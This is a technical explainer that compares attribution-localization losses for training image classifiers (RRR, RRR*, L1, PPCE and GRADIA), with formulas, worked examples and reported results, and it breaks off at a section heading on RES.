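# Training image classifiers with attribution localization losses: the RRR, L1 and energy objectives compared

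## What does it mean to train a classifier on its own attribution maps?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a picture and returns a score for each class it covers, such as "bicycle" or "cat". Developers usually train it on labels alone, using an optimizer that adjusts the network's weights until the scores agree with the labels. This procedure doesn't control which part of the picture the score comes from. Bicycles often appear with people in everyday photographs, so a network can lower its training error by treating a person as evidence for a bicycle. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) shows a photograph in which the person raises the classifier's bicycle score. Such a cue is called a shortcut because it predicts the label in the training data without being part of the intended task. A classifier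 that depends on it may miss a bicycle with nobody nearby.

Researchers can spot such a shortcut with an attribution map, a heatmap that scores how much each image location contributes to one class's output. Attribution guidance makes this map a second training target. The network has to predict the right label, and its map for that label has to fall on the object that a human annotator marked. A network trained this way is called a guided model, and the same network trained without the second target is the baseline. Researchers have proposed several penalties for maps that miss the object, chiefly the right-for-the-right-reasons (RRR) loss, the L1 loss and the energy loss. The rest of the training setup is the same for all of them.

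### The mask and the joint objective

The annotation is used in training as a mask. For a class k, the mask M_k is a grid the same size as the image, with 1 inside any bounding box of that class and 0 everywhere else. A picture with three bicycles has one bicycle mask, the union of the three boxes. Boxes are crude because they include the pavement visible between the wheels and perhaps the rider's legs, but Rao and colleagues use them because they cost much less than pixel-exact outlines.

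Training then minimizes the sum of two losses:

L = L_class + λ · L_loc

L_class is the classification loss. Rao and colleagues use binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, because their images can have several labels. L_loc is the localization loss, which compares the attribution map with the mask. The guidance weight λ sets how much L_loc counts relative to L_class. At λ = 0 the guided model is the baseline, and increasing λ trades more classification performance for a better-localized attribution map.

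A value of λ is hard to interpret without knowing which loss it weights. Some localization losses sum over all pixels and others average over them, so their raw sizes differ greatly. The weights that Rao and colleagues tried for RRR*, a generalized form of the RRR loss, are between 200 and 500 times smaller than those they tried for the L1 loss. The mask is needed only during training, after which the guided model takes only an image as input.

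### One training step

As in ordinary training, the network first computes class scores for a batch of images in each step, and L_class compares them with the labels.

The next step is to compute the attribution map. A photograph with a bicycle, a person and a dog has three maps, one per class, and each needs its own backward pass through the network. To limit computation, Rao and colleagues pick one of the true classes at random for each image and compute only that class's map, A_k. They evaluate the finished model on the maps of all classes, so the shortcut in training does not inflate the results.

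The raw numbers in A_k have no fixed scale, which makes a direct comparison with a mask of zeros and ones meaningless. Two normalizations are in use:

Â_k = A_k / max |A_k|

Â_k⁺ = A_k⁺ / max A_k⁺

Here A_k⁺ is the positive part of the map, with every negative entry set to zero. Suppose a bicycle map has four regions: a wheel with attribution 4, the frame with 2, a bystander with 3, and a sofa with −8, since the sofa counts against a bicycle. Dividing the map by its largest absolute value gives 0.5, 0.25, 0.375 and −1. Dividing the positive part by its maximum gives 1, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.

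Both versions discard the overall strength of the attributions. Multiplying every entry by ten leaves the result unchanged, so shrinking the whole map does not reduce the penalty. The first version keeps the sign and relative size of all entries, while the second also discards all evidence against the class. In the example, the sofa influences the bicycle score more than anything else in the picture, but the second version removes it. A loss built on the positive part therefore cannot penalize a classifier for using the sofa to rule out bicycles. The first version's weakness is that one large negative entry makes all the positive ones look small.

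The localization loss now compares the map with M_k and returns a single number. (The energy loss can use A_k⁺ directly, because it is a ratio and the scale cancels.) To update the network, the optimizer needs the derivative of the whole objective with respect to every weight. This is routine for L_class, but for L_loc the derivative has to pass from the loss to the map and then back through the calculation that produced it.

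### Why the attribution method must be differentiable

That last requirement rules out methods such as LIME and RISE, which score image regions by perturbing the image and recording how the output changes. Rao and colleagues exclude both as non-differentiable. Most of the remaining methods compute their maps from gradients, so L_loc already contains the derivative of a class score with respect to the image, and training on it means differentiating that derivative.

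The standard name for this is double backpropagation. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) describes it as joining the forward and backward passes into one network of twice the depth. This network outputs the attribution map, and ordinary backpropagation through it gives the weight updates. The extra computation is moderate. For a network with n layers, Etmann counts 2n − 1 computationally heavy linear operations in an ordinary training step. Penalizing the image gradient of a raw class score roughly doubles the count, to 4n − 1, when the network uses the most common type of activation function.

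That common activation function is the ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU network divides the space of possible images into regions. Within each region, the class score is a linear function of the pixels plus a constant, so its gradient with respect to the pixels is the same everywhere in the region. This raises the question of what the optimizer can learn from a map built from that gradient.

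Within a region where the same ReLU units stay switched on, the gradient is constant in the pixels but changes with the weights. For example, a single unit with the output f(x) = v · ReLU(wx + b), where v = 2, w = 3 and b = 0, has the gradient v · w = 6 with respect to x for any positive x. Lowering w to 2.9 reduces the gradient to 5.8, so a penalty on the gradient gives the optimizer a direction in which to move w, and likewise v. A small change in b doesn't affect the gradient as long as the unit stays switched on. Etmann shows that within a region of a deep network, the image gradient also depends on the weights of each layer but not on the biases.

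The gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, which creates discontinuities in the loss that the optimizer minimizes. Etmann argues that averaging over a batch of images smooths them out. His demonstration uses a tiny network fitted to a sine curve, so it illustrates the claim more than it proves it. However, Rao and colleagues successfully trained full-sized networks, which suggests that the discontinuities are not a major obstacle in practice.

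### How the methods compute a map

Attribution methods divide the credit for a prediction among the parts of an image, and their results often differ. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also warn that gradient-based attributions are associational, meaning they do not in general show how the score would change if someone intervened on the image. Both problems matter more in training than in inspection, because the penalty acts only on the quantity the chosen method computes.

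The simplest choice is the input gradient, ∇_X f_k(X), where f_k(X) is the score of class k for the image X. It gives the rate at which the score changes as each pixel gets brighter or darker, and it takes one backward pass to compute. But it doesn't measure how much a pixel contributes to the score. For example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the input is responsible for the whole output, but the gradient is zero. This problem is called saturation, and it means that a penalty on the gradient would overlook such an input.

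Input times gradient, X ⊙ ∇_X f_k(X), multiplies each pixel value by its gradient (⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication). In a purely linear model, the product is exactly the pixel's share of the score. In the saturated example, it is still zero. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) point out in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* that the output of an ordinary ReLU network is a linear function of the pixels plus a bias term that depends on the region of input space, and that the product assigns this bias term to no pixel. The map therefore accounts for only part of the score.

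Integrated Gradients closes both gaps by looking at more than one point. It starts from a reference image, often all zeros, moves in a straight line to the actual image, and adds up the gradients on the way:

IG_i(x) = x_i · ∫₀¹ (∂f_k/∂x_i)(αx) dα

Here x_i is one pixel value and α runs from 0, the all-zero reference, to 1, the full image. In the saturated example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the correct amount. In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the image's score and the reference's score, a property called completeness. However, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) report in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* that approximating the integral usually takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations per map, which is manageable for one image but too slow for a training loop.

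Hesse and colleagues remove the bias term from every layer of the network and call the result an X-DNN. If the activation and pooling functions are of the usual kind (ReLU, max pooling, average pooling), scaling the image by a positive factor α then scales the score by the same factor: f(αx) = α f(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to x shows that the gradient at αx equals the gradient at x. The gradient is therefore constant along the path from the all-zero reference to the image, and Integrated Gradients reduces to input times gradient, which takes a single backward pass. The mean relative difference between the two attributions was 93.8 percent on an ordinary ResNet-50 image network and 0.0 percent on its X-DNN version. Removing the biases lowered the ResNet-50's top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, from 92.56 to 91.12 percent, and the drop was smaller for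 the two other architectures they tried. Because the reference is fixed at zero, pixels with values close to zero tend to receive low attributions whatever they depict.

B-cos networks carry the redesign further. An ordinary unit computes the dot product of its weights w and its input x, which depends on the length of both and on the cosine of the angle between them. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, rescale the weights to length one (written ŵ) and give the cosine extra influence:

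B-cos(x; w) = ŵᵀx · |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

With B = 1, a B-cos unit is an ordinary linear unit. With B = 2, a unit whose weights are at 60 degrees to its input outputs a quarter of its maximum, while a linear unit would output half. Only weights well aligned with the input produce large outputs, so training pushes the weights toward patterns that occur in images of the class, and the resulting maps look much less noisy.

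For a given image, the cosine factors are fixed numbers, so each layer is a matrix and f(x) = W(x) x, where W(x) is the product of these matrices. The contribution map for class k is the entry-by-entry product of the k-th row of W(x) and the image, summed over the color channels at each pixel. Because there are no bias terms inside the network, the contributions add up exactly to the class score. Böhle and colleagues give the network six input channels so that dark areas don't drop out of the map: red, green, blue, and one minus each of them.

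The original B-cos code needed one change before its maps could be used for guidance. It detached W(x) from the chain of calculations that backpropagation follows. This doesn't matter for viewing a map, but it prevents the gradient of a localization loss from reaching the weights through W(x). Rao and colleagues wrote a version that keeps W(x) in the chain.

Grad-CAM, the most common choice in earlier work on guidance, does not operate on pixels. It uses the activations of the last convolutional layer, a stack of coarse grids U_c (one per channel c) that each respond to some visual feature. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradient of the class score over all locations of a channel, which gives the channel a weight α_c, and then combine the grids:

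Grad-CAM_k = ReLU(Σ_c α_c · U_c)

Grad-CAM gives a channel a large weight if raising its activation would raise the class score. A final ReLU removes locations with negative influence, which Selvaraju and colleagues reason probably belong to other classes. The map therefore contains no evidence against the class, and the two normalizations give the same result on it. The map is also coarse, with 14 by 14 cells in the older networks that Grad-CAM was introduced for.

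### Guidance depth

Grad-CAM is usually computed at the last convolutional layer and the other methods at the input image, but this is only a convention, and it makes the methods harder to compare. Rao and colleagues separate the method from the layer. They treat the activations at any chosen layer as the input, compute attributions with respect to them, and enlarge the result to the image's size by bilinear interpolation, so that the same mask can be used at every layer. The chosen layer is called the guidance depth. On a ResNet-50 they use five depths: the input image, the outputs of three intermediate stages, and the final spatial layer.

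An attribution map at the input can separate a wheel spoke from the gap beside it, but computing it requires a backward pass through the entire network. At the final layer, the backward pass is very short, but the map is coarse. Each cell draws on a wide patch of the image, so a high value is weaker evidence about the exact pixels beneath it.

The depth at which attributions are computed also determines how much the choice of attribution method matters. After its final spatial layer, a ResNet-50 only averages each channel over all locations and applies one linear layer, so the gradient is the same at every location of a channel and Grad-CAM's averaging step changes nothing. Input times gradient and Grad-CAM then give the same attributions, except that Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, and Rao and colleagues found nearly the same results for both. At the input, the methods differ, and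 how well guidance works depends heavily on whether the network is ordinary, X-DNN or B-cos.

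## What does the right-for-the-right-reasons (RRR) loss penalize?

The RRR loss, introduced in *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017), penalizes a classifier wherever its output is sensitive to a pixel that an annotator has marked as irrelevant. It measures this sensitivity at the input image with the plain gradient, the simplest attribution method. RRR is the earliest of the three main localization losses.

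### The 2017 loss

L = − Σ_n Σ_k y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d ( R_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk )² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

The index n runs over the images, k over the classes and d over the input values of an image. The first term is cross-entropy, where y_nk is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ŷ_nk is the probability the network assigns to class k. The last term is weight decay, which keeps the network's weights θ small and so makes its output change more smoothly.

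The middle term is new. In it, R_nd (A_nd in the original notation) is 1 if input value d is irrelevant for image n, and 0 otherwise. R therefore marks what the network should avoid, whereas a mask M marks the object. For each marked value, the loss takes the derivative of the summed log-probabilities with respect to that value, squares it and adds it to the total. Unmarked values and images without annotation add nothing, so a developer can annotate only part of the training set.

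The RRR loss differentiates the sum of the log-probabilities over all classes. Ross and colleagues chose this by trial, because log-probabilities worked better than probabilities and the sum was slightly more stable than the predicted class alone. The two-class case may explain why the sum helps. If p is the probability of the first class and s is its score minus the other class's score, the derivative of log p + log(1 − p) with respect to x_d is (1 − 2p) · ∂s/∂x_d. At p = 0.99 the factor 1 − 2p is −0.98, so the penalty acts on almost the full sensitivity of the score. With the log-probability of the predicted class alone, the factor would be only 0.01, and a confident network could depend heavily on a marked pixel with almost no penalty. At p = 0.5, however, the factor for the sum is zero, so the penalty vanishes however sensitive the score is to the pixel.

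"Right for the Right Reasons" also considers the opposite approach, making gradients large in relevant places, but rejects it because a good classifier should often have small gradients even on the object. If an image lies far from the decision boundary, a slight change to the object shouldn't alter the answer. Nobody knows in advance how large the relevant gradients should be, whereas the target for an irrelevant pixel is zero. The paper penalizes gradients on the marked pixels instead of deleting the pixels because annotators make mistakes, and a penalty still lets the network use a wrongly marked pixel if doing so greatly helps it predict the labels.

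### Why the penalty can change what the network learns

A model with two weights shows the effect. Suppose the score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ measures the object, x₂ measures the background, and the two are always equal in the training data. The score on that data is then (w₁ + w₂)x₁. If fitting the labels requires w₁ + w₂ = 2, the weights (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2) all fit equally well, and more data of the same kind cannot distinguish them.

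Ordinary training tends toward (1, 1). Both weights receive identical updates, so they stay equal if they start at zero. Weight decay also favors this solution, because 1² + 1² = 2 is less than 2² + 0² = 4. If an annotator marks the background as irrelevant, the RRR penalty is λw₂², because the derivative of the score with respect to x₂ is w₂. Of all the pairs that fit the labels, only (2, 0) makes this penalty zero.

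The guided and unguided weights give different scores when the object and background features have different values. For a test image with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the guided weights (2, 0) give a score of 2, and the unguided weights (1, 1) give 0.

In this example, guidance does not worsen the fit on the training data, because the object alone is enough to predict the label. If the background carried information that the object lacked, reducing w₂ would worsen the fit, and λ would determine by how much. The example is also linear, so its gradient is the same for every image, whereas a deep network's gradient varies between images. Later critics of RRR concentrated on this difference.

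### The first experiments

Ross and colleagues used a small network with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units, and set the penalty weight λ₁ to 1000 in most experiments. They recommend raising λ₁ until the cross-entropy and the gradient penalty are about equally large, rather than choosing it by accuracy on held-out validation images, as is usual. Those images normally contain the same shortcut as the training images, so a network that used the shortcut would score well on them. Changing λ₁ by a factor of ten made little difference, but when it was much larger, the penalty outweighed the cross-entropy so heavily that the network failed to learn from the labels and its predictions were no better than guesses.

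"Right for the Right Reasons" first tests the loss on 5 × 5 color images. In one class, the four corner pixels have the same color and the three top-middle pixels all differ. In the other class, neither holds. Either rule is enough to classify the images perfectly, but a network trained on labels alone learned the corner rule at every restart. Marking the corners as irrelevant moved the largest gradients to the top-middle pixels. This switch took about 1,000 annotated examples, or 5 percent of the dataset, but only 50 when every training batch included annotated examples. Over a wide range of intermediate settings, the network used a mixture of both rules.

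The evidence for the switch is weaker than it looks, because both rules give the same answers on the test images and the model's rule was inferred from its input gradients, which the RRR loss had penalized.

Decoy MNIST avoids this problem. It adds a 4 × 4 gray square to a random corner of each image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The shade of the square encodes the digit in the training images (255 − 25y for digit y) but is random in the test images. Without the penalty, the network reached 99.6 percent accuracy on the training images and 55 percent on the test images. With the squares marked as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to 96 percent, the level that the same network reaches on plain MNIST. A network that still relied on the shade could not have done this. Ross (2018) concludes in his master's thesis, *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*,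 that the penalty "actually changes why our model makes predictions". This seems right for Decoy MNIST, though the shortcut was easy to penalize because it was small, known in advance and exactly marked.

Ross and colleagues also tried the penalty without annotations. They trained a network, marked the input values with the largest gradients as irrelevant, and trained a new network with the penalty applied to those values, then repeated the process. One round recovered the baseline accuracy on Decoy MNIST, but by the last round the networks had started to use some of the decoy squares again. The procedure produces several classifiers that work in different ways, and an expert still has to decide which one is right.

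### Other attribution methods in the same penalty

The penalty needs only a differentiable attribution map, so other researchers soon replaced the input gradient with other attribution methods. One variant uses Grad-CAM. Another, right for the better reasons (RBR), uses influence functions, which require second derivatives. Contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP) separates the marked region's contribution to the prediction from that of the rest of the image, and penalizes the marked region's contribution.

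Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, compared these variants using a small convolutional network on Decoy MNIST and Decoy Fashion-MNIST, a version with pictures of clothing. Besides accuracy, they measured the share of the decoy square where the attribution map exceeded a fixed threshold. The last two columns give this share for Decoy MNIST, first on input-gradient maps and then on Grad-CAM maps. All figures are percentages.

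| Penalty | Test accuracy, Decoy MNIST | Test accuracy, Decoy Fashion-MNIST | Square active, input gradient | Square active, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9 | 58.3 | 23.1 | 38.7 |
| RRR | 98.8 | 89.4 | 0.0 | 13.3 |
| RRR with Grad-CAM | 97.4 | 78.6 | 11.9 | 1.5 |
| RBR | 99.1 | 87.6 | 2.0 | 15.2 |
| CDEP | 97.1 | 76.7 | 15.0 | 27.8 |

Without decoy squares, the same network reached 98.8 and 89.1 percent accuracy, so the original RRR recovered all the accuracy lost to the decoys. The alternatives did no better overall, and two did clearly worse on the clothing images. RRR and its Grad-CAM variant each removed the square almost completely from the kind of map used in training but only partly from the other kind, so a clean map of the kind used in training overstates the improvement.

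One check used deliberately useless annotations, which marked a patch containing neither the digit nor the square and so should have had no effect. With RRR, they raised Decoy MNIST accuracy by 3.3 points, compared with 19.9 points for correct annotations. CDEP gained 17.8 points from the useless annotations and 18.2 from the correct ones, so almost none of its benefit came from what the annotator had marked. RBR lost 22.1 points with the useless annotations. Friedrich and colleagues also tried switching the penalties on only after 50 epochs of ordinary training. RRR's accuracy dropped sharply before it recovered, while CDEP and RBR never recovered.

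The benchmark also included photographs of skin lesions in which colored patches next to the lesion served as a shortcut. None of the variants improved accuracy on test images without patches, even though the maps highlighted less of the patch area. On one example image, the RRR-trained network's map highlighted the dark corners, which nobody had marked. RRR discourages a network from using the marked cues without directing it to the lesion.

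Other comparisons have ranked the variants differently. *Interpretations are useful* (2019), which introduced CDEP, found that only CDEP removed a color bias from MNIST digits, while RRR and a third method failed. *Concept Distillation* (2023) added each of the three penalties to its own method, and RRR's penalty worked best on MNIST variants with misleading colors, textures or squares. Color is an awkward test for a penalty based on location because the misleading color can sit on the same pixels as the digit.

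### Gradients between the training images

A more basic criticism is that RRR makes the gradient small only at the training images, so the network may still react to the background in images that lie between them. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with points in a plane, where the horizontal position determines the class and the vertical position is irrelevant. With RRR, the decision boundary ran vertically near every training point, as intended, but it curved in the gaps and became straight only with strong weight decay. The paper also proves a version of this result for Gaussian processes, a statistical model of smooth functions. Even if the gradient is exactly zero at each training point, the output still shifts when the irrelevant feature changes, unless the whole function is very smooth.

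Strong weight decay also weakens the network's response to the object, and RRR can have the same side effect. Its penalty depends on the absolute size of the gradients, so a network can reduce it by becoming less sensitive to everything. Heo and colleagues found signs of this on a harder Decoy MNIST, in which half of each image is a decoy and the two halves swap places at random. In their best RRR network, the typical gradient in the decoy half had a length of only 0.0023, but this was still 26 percent of the gradient in the digit half. They also tested robust training, which varies the irrelevant pixels and trains the network to keep predicting the right label. One form of it left a much larger gradient in the decoy half, 6.7, but this was only 5 percent of the gradient in the digit half.

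RRR and robust training complemented each other. On this dataset, RRR raised test accuracy from 15.1 to 72.5 percent, robust training alone reached about 68 percent, and the combination reached 96.9 percent. CDEP stayed at 14.5 percent. RRR's weakness was clearer on a small set of real photographs from Salient ImageNet, where annotators have marked relevant and irrelevant regions. There, RRR lowered accuracy from 96.4 to 88.3 percent and raised a score for relative sensitivity to the relevant region only from 47.9 to 52.5.

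Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, revise the penalty itself. Their loss, R4, replaces the gradient at the training image with the largest gradient found nearby:

max over ‖ξ‖ < ε of ‖ R ⊙ ∇_x f(x + R ⊙ ξ) ‖

The perturbation ξ changes only the marked pixels, by at most ε. Finding the true maximum is infeasible for a large network, so R4 approximates it by random sampling, by a gradient-guided search, or by interval arithmetic, which gives a guaranteed upper bound. On Decoy MNIST, accuracy on the worst group of images was 22.4 percent without guidance, 85.4 percent with RRR and 94.7 percent with the interval version of R4. On photographs of plant leaves, where the background is the shortcut, the corresponding accuracies were 52.5, 64.8 and 82.3 percent. RRR's results on the leaves varied between runs, with a standard deviation of about 21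 points.

These tests show that RRR usually helps and that better methods exist, at least for small networks. However, both papers promote a competitor to RRR, and Piratla and Wicker worked on both, so an independent replication would be valuable. The Decoy MNIST figures are not comparable because the networks differ and Heo and colleagues built a different dataset.

### RRR*: the generalized version

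Rao and colleagues adapted the loss to everyday photographs with several labeled objects, from the PASCAL VOC and MS COCO collections. Their version, RRR*, is

L_loc,k = Σ_h Σ_w (1 − M_k,hw) · Â_k,hw²

where h and w are the row and column of a pixel and Â_k is the map divided by its largest absolute value. The squared penalty on irrelevant places remains, but much else is different.

Ross and colleagues marked only a specific, known shortcut. The factor 1 − M_k instead covers everything outside the object's bounding boxes. The annotator therefore doesn't need to know what the shortcut is, which helps with photographs where nobody has found it yet. But RRR* also penalizes legitimate context, such as a road that helps to identify a blurry car.

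RRR* can use an attribution map from any differentiable method, at any guidance depth, so it can penalize contributions to the score as well as sensitivity to small changes. Each map is for a single class, whereas the original loss summed over all classes. This matters when a photograph shows a bicycle and a person, because a single set of marks for all classes can't be correct for both the bicycle score, where the person is irrelevant, and the person score, where the person is essential.

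Normalization makes the biggest difference to what the loss penalizes. RRR* measures attributions outside the mask relative to the map's highest peak, so reducing the network's sensitivity to every pixel equally lowers the original penalty but not RRR*. If the peak lies outside the mask, that pixel alone contributes 1 to the loss. If it lies inside, doubling it while the rest of the map stays the same cuts the loss to a quarter. RRR* therefore indirectly encourages higher attribution on the object, although the formula contains no explicit reward for it.

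Because the loss squares attributions, it penalizes negative ones as much as positive ones, including background evidence against a class. Squaring also penalizes strong, isolated attributions far more than weak, diffuse ones. One background pixel with an attribution of 1 adds as much to the loss as a hundred with attributions of 0.1.

Like the original, RRR* has the weakness of evaluating the map only at the training images. It also places no direct constraint on the map inside the mask. The peak there could be negative, in which case the object would count against its own class, and only the classification loss discourages this. A map with a single bright pixel on the saddle satisfies RRR* as well as one that covers the whole bicycle, and so does a map with a single bright pixel on the pavement between the wheels.

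## What does the L1 loss ask of an attribution map?

The L1 loss gives every pixel of the attribution map a target value, 1 inside the object's bounding boxes and 0 outside them. RRR* sets no target inside the boxes, so a single bright pixel on the saddle can satisfy it. The L1 loss reaches its minimum only when the map fills the whole box. In the notation of Rao and colleagues, it is

L_loc,k = (1 / (H · W)) Σ_h Σ_w | M_k,hw − Â⁺_k,hw |

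where H and W are the height and width of the image, and Â_k⁺ is the positive part of the map divided by its maximum. The name comes from the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of numbers. Here the sum becomes a mean over all pixels.

### A target for every pixel

A pixel inside the box contributes 1 − Â⁺ to the loss, and a pixel outside it contributes Â⁺. In the earlier four-region example, the normalized positive map was 1 on the wheel, 0.5 on the frame, 0.75 on the bystander and 0 on the sofa. If the box contains the wheel and the frame, the four contributions are 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0, and their mean is 0.31. The loss reaches zero only when the map is 1 on both the wheel and the frame and 0 on both the bystander and the sofa.

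Because the loss uses only the positive part of the map, a wheel with negative attribution for "bicycle" adds the same loss as a wheel with zero attribution. The negative values also give the optimizer no direct signal, because a small change to one leaves its positive part at zero. The derivative at that pixel is therefore zero, even though the pixel is as far from its target as it can be.

The L1 loss penalizes weak, widespread attributions outside the box more heavily than RRR* does. A hundred background pixels with an attribution of 0.1 each add ten times as much to the L1 loss in total as one pixel with an attribution of 1, but both cases add the same amount to RRR*.

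The target inside the box causes a different problem, because it is 1 everywhere, including on the pavement between a bicycle's wheels. Suppose the box covers half the image and the bicycle covers 40 percent of the box. A map with 1 on every bicycle pixel and 0 elsewhere has a loss of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. A map with 1 on every pixel in the box and 0 outside it has a loss of zero, even though it locates the bicycle less precisely.

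On the input map of a B-cos network, bright pavement means that the pavement counts as evidence for a bicycle. The L1 loss's target is more reasonable at the final layer, where a cell over the pavement depends on a wide patch of the image that may include both wheels. Rao and colleagues show that RRR* and the energy loss produce sparse input maps on a B-cos network, while the L1 loss produces a smoother one. The L1 loss's tendency to fill the box helps it on IoU but also makes it sensitive to loosely drawn boxes.

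### Large and small objects

The pressure to fill the box depends on the size of the box. Let s be the share of the image that the box covers, and let m_in and m_out be the mean values of the normalized map inside and outside it. The loss is then

L_loc,k = s · (1 − m_in) + (1 − s) · m_out

If the map has a single bright pixel inside the box and is dark everywhere else, m_in is almost zero and m_out is exactly zero, so the loss is almost s. Filling the box therefore lowers the loss by about 0.50 if the box covers half the image, but by only about 0.02 if it covers 2 percent. λ is the same for every image, so it cannot make up for this difference in how much the loss penalizes the same fault.

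For a small object, even weak attribution across the background can outweigh the benefit of filling the box. With s = 0.02, a mean background value of just over 0.02 adds as much to the loss as leaving the whole box at zero. A network that cannot highlight a small object without some attribution spilling around it may therefore get a lower loss from a narrow peak.

The position of a narrow peak also has little effect on the L1 loss. Moving a single bright pixel from inside the box to outside it raises the loss by 2 / (H · W), or 0.00004 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The loss differs greatly between a map that fills the box and one that fills the background, but only slightly between two maps that are dark almost everywhere.

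### L1 sparsity penalties

Machine learning has another, older use for the term L1, and it means nearly the opposite. An L1 sparsity penalty adds up the absolute values of some quantity and pushes the sum toward zero, which tends to leave a few large values and many that are close to zero. Ross, Lage and Doshi-Velez, in *The Neural LASSO* (2017), apply such a penalty to input gradients:

L = L_class + λ · Σ_d | ∂/∂x_d (1/K) Σ_k log ŷ_k |

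K is the number of classes. Like the RRR loss, the L1 loss uses the gradient of the summed log-probabilities, but its formula contains no mask. It therefore requires no annotator, and it penalizes sensitivity to the object as much as sensitivity to the background.

Ross and colleagues measured the penalty's effect by counting the input values whose gradient was at least a tenth of the largest gradient for the same example. On MNIST, the penalty reduced the average count from 408 to 166 and accuracy from 99.3 to 99.1 percent. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs, the count barely changed (1,472 to 1,432) and accuracy fell from 80.9 to 79.3 percent. The largest gain was in predicting which sepsis patients would die in hospital, where the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which measures how well a classifier ranks positive examples above negative ones, rose from 0.708 to 0.827.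 AUC also rose from 0.943 to 0.994 on artificial data in which only two of 49 inputs determined each label, but it fell from 0.900 to 0.820 on newsgroup posts. Sparsity seems to be a good assumption when few inputs matter, which is rarely true of an object's pixels.

For a box of four pixels, a map with 1 on all four has an L1 distance of 0 from the mask and an L1 norm (the sum of its absolute values) of 4. A map with a single 1 in the box has a distance of 3 and a norm of 1. Inside the box, the localization loss therefore favors the filled map, while the sparsity penalty favors the single peak. Outside the box, both push attributions toward zero.

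### The PPCE loss

The per-pixel cross-entropy (PPCE) loss also has a target of 1 throughout the box, but it ignores everything outside. It derives from HAICS, a framework that Shen, Liao and colleagues (2021) presented in *Human-AI interactive and continuous sensemaking*. Their browser tool shows people a classifier's attribution maps and collects corrections as scribbles drawn on top. They report a significant gain in accuracy on a real-world dataset. The version that Rao and colleagues tested is

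L_loc,k = − (1 / ‖M_k‖₁) Σ_h Σ_w M_k,hw · log Â⁺_k,hw

Here ‖M_k‖₁ is the number of pixels in the mask. Dividing by it makes the L1 loss independent of object size, so a half-bright box has a loss of 0.69 whether it is large or small.

PPCE omits the second term of ordinary cross-entropy, (1 − M) · log(1 − Â⁺), which penalizes attribution outside the mask. A map that is 1 across the entire image therefore has a loss of zero. PPCE penalizes background attribution only indirectly, through the normalization. If the brightest pixel lies on a bystander and is twice as bright as any pixel on the bicycle, no bicycle pixel can exceed 0.5 after normalization. Dimming the bystander then lowers the loss, but only until the bystander is no brighter than the bicycle.

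The logarithm also makes PPCE very sensitive to dark pixels inside the box. A pixel with value 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one with value 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. The loss grows without limit as the value approaches zero, so a single pixel at zero makes the whole loss infinite. Such pixels are common because normalization sets every negative attribution to zero. Code that uses PPCE therefore needs to set a small positive minimum for the map's values. Even then, the darkest pixels dominate the loss, and in a bounding box these may well show the pavement rather than the object. In the B-cos example above, PPCE changed the map only slightly.

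### GRADIA

Rao and colleagues credit the L1 loss to two methods from the same research group, GRADIA and RES. Gao, Sun and colleagues designed GRADIA (*Aligning Eyes between Humans and Deep Neural Network through Interactive Attention Alignment*, 2022) to fine-tune a classifier that already works but sometimes relies on the wrong part of the image. They tested it on classifying the person in a photograph as a man or a woman, a task where objects such as snowboards and kitchenware can act as shortcuts.

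A human annotator reviews the classifier's Grad-CAM maps and judges a map "reasonable" if the highlighted area shows enough to identify the person's gender and includes nothing irrelevant. The annotator then draws a mask for every image with an unreasonable map or a wrong prediction. Fine-tuning combines the classification loss with the distance between map and mask, and the developer can weight the two differently for each type of failure. For example, the distance can get more weight when the prediction is right but the map is unreasonable. Gao and colleagues chose absolute over squared differences because squared differences were more sensitive to annotation errors and produced high losses along the borders of the masks.

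The main experiment used 5,000 photographs from MS COCO: 3,500 for training a ResNet-50, 750 for finding bad maps and fine-tuning, and 750 for testing. The annotator drew 295 masks. Compared with fine-tuning on labels alone, GRADIA raised the mean IoU from 0.23 to 0.36 and the share of maps that a majority of three annotators found reasonable from 45.2 to 81.6 percent. Accuracy rose from 82.13 to 82.93 percent, which was not a significant difference. With only the 119 masks for misclassified images, the share of reasonable maps was 72.4 percent.

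The guided model misclassified 128 test images, compared with 134 for the baseline, but the number of errors with a reasonable map rose from 33 to 94. Gao and colleagues treat the increase as a side effect of maps that became smaller and sometimes no longer showed anything recognizable. The shrinkage is surprising because the loss rewards filling the mask. The size effect described above may be responsible, since suppressing the background reduces the loss more than filling a small mask does.

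A second experiment compared GRADIA with an attention branch network, which produces its map with a separate set of layers. Training that network on 433 corrected maps raised its IoU from 0.19 to 0.29, but the share of maps that people judged reasonable fell from 22.9 to 5.9 percent because the maps spread to surrounding objects.

### RES and imprecise masks

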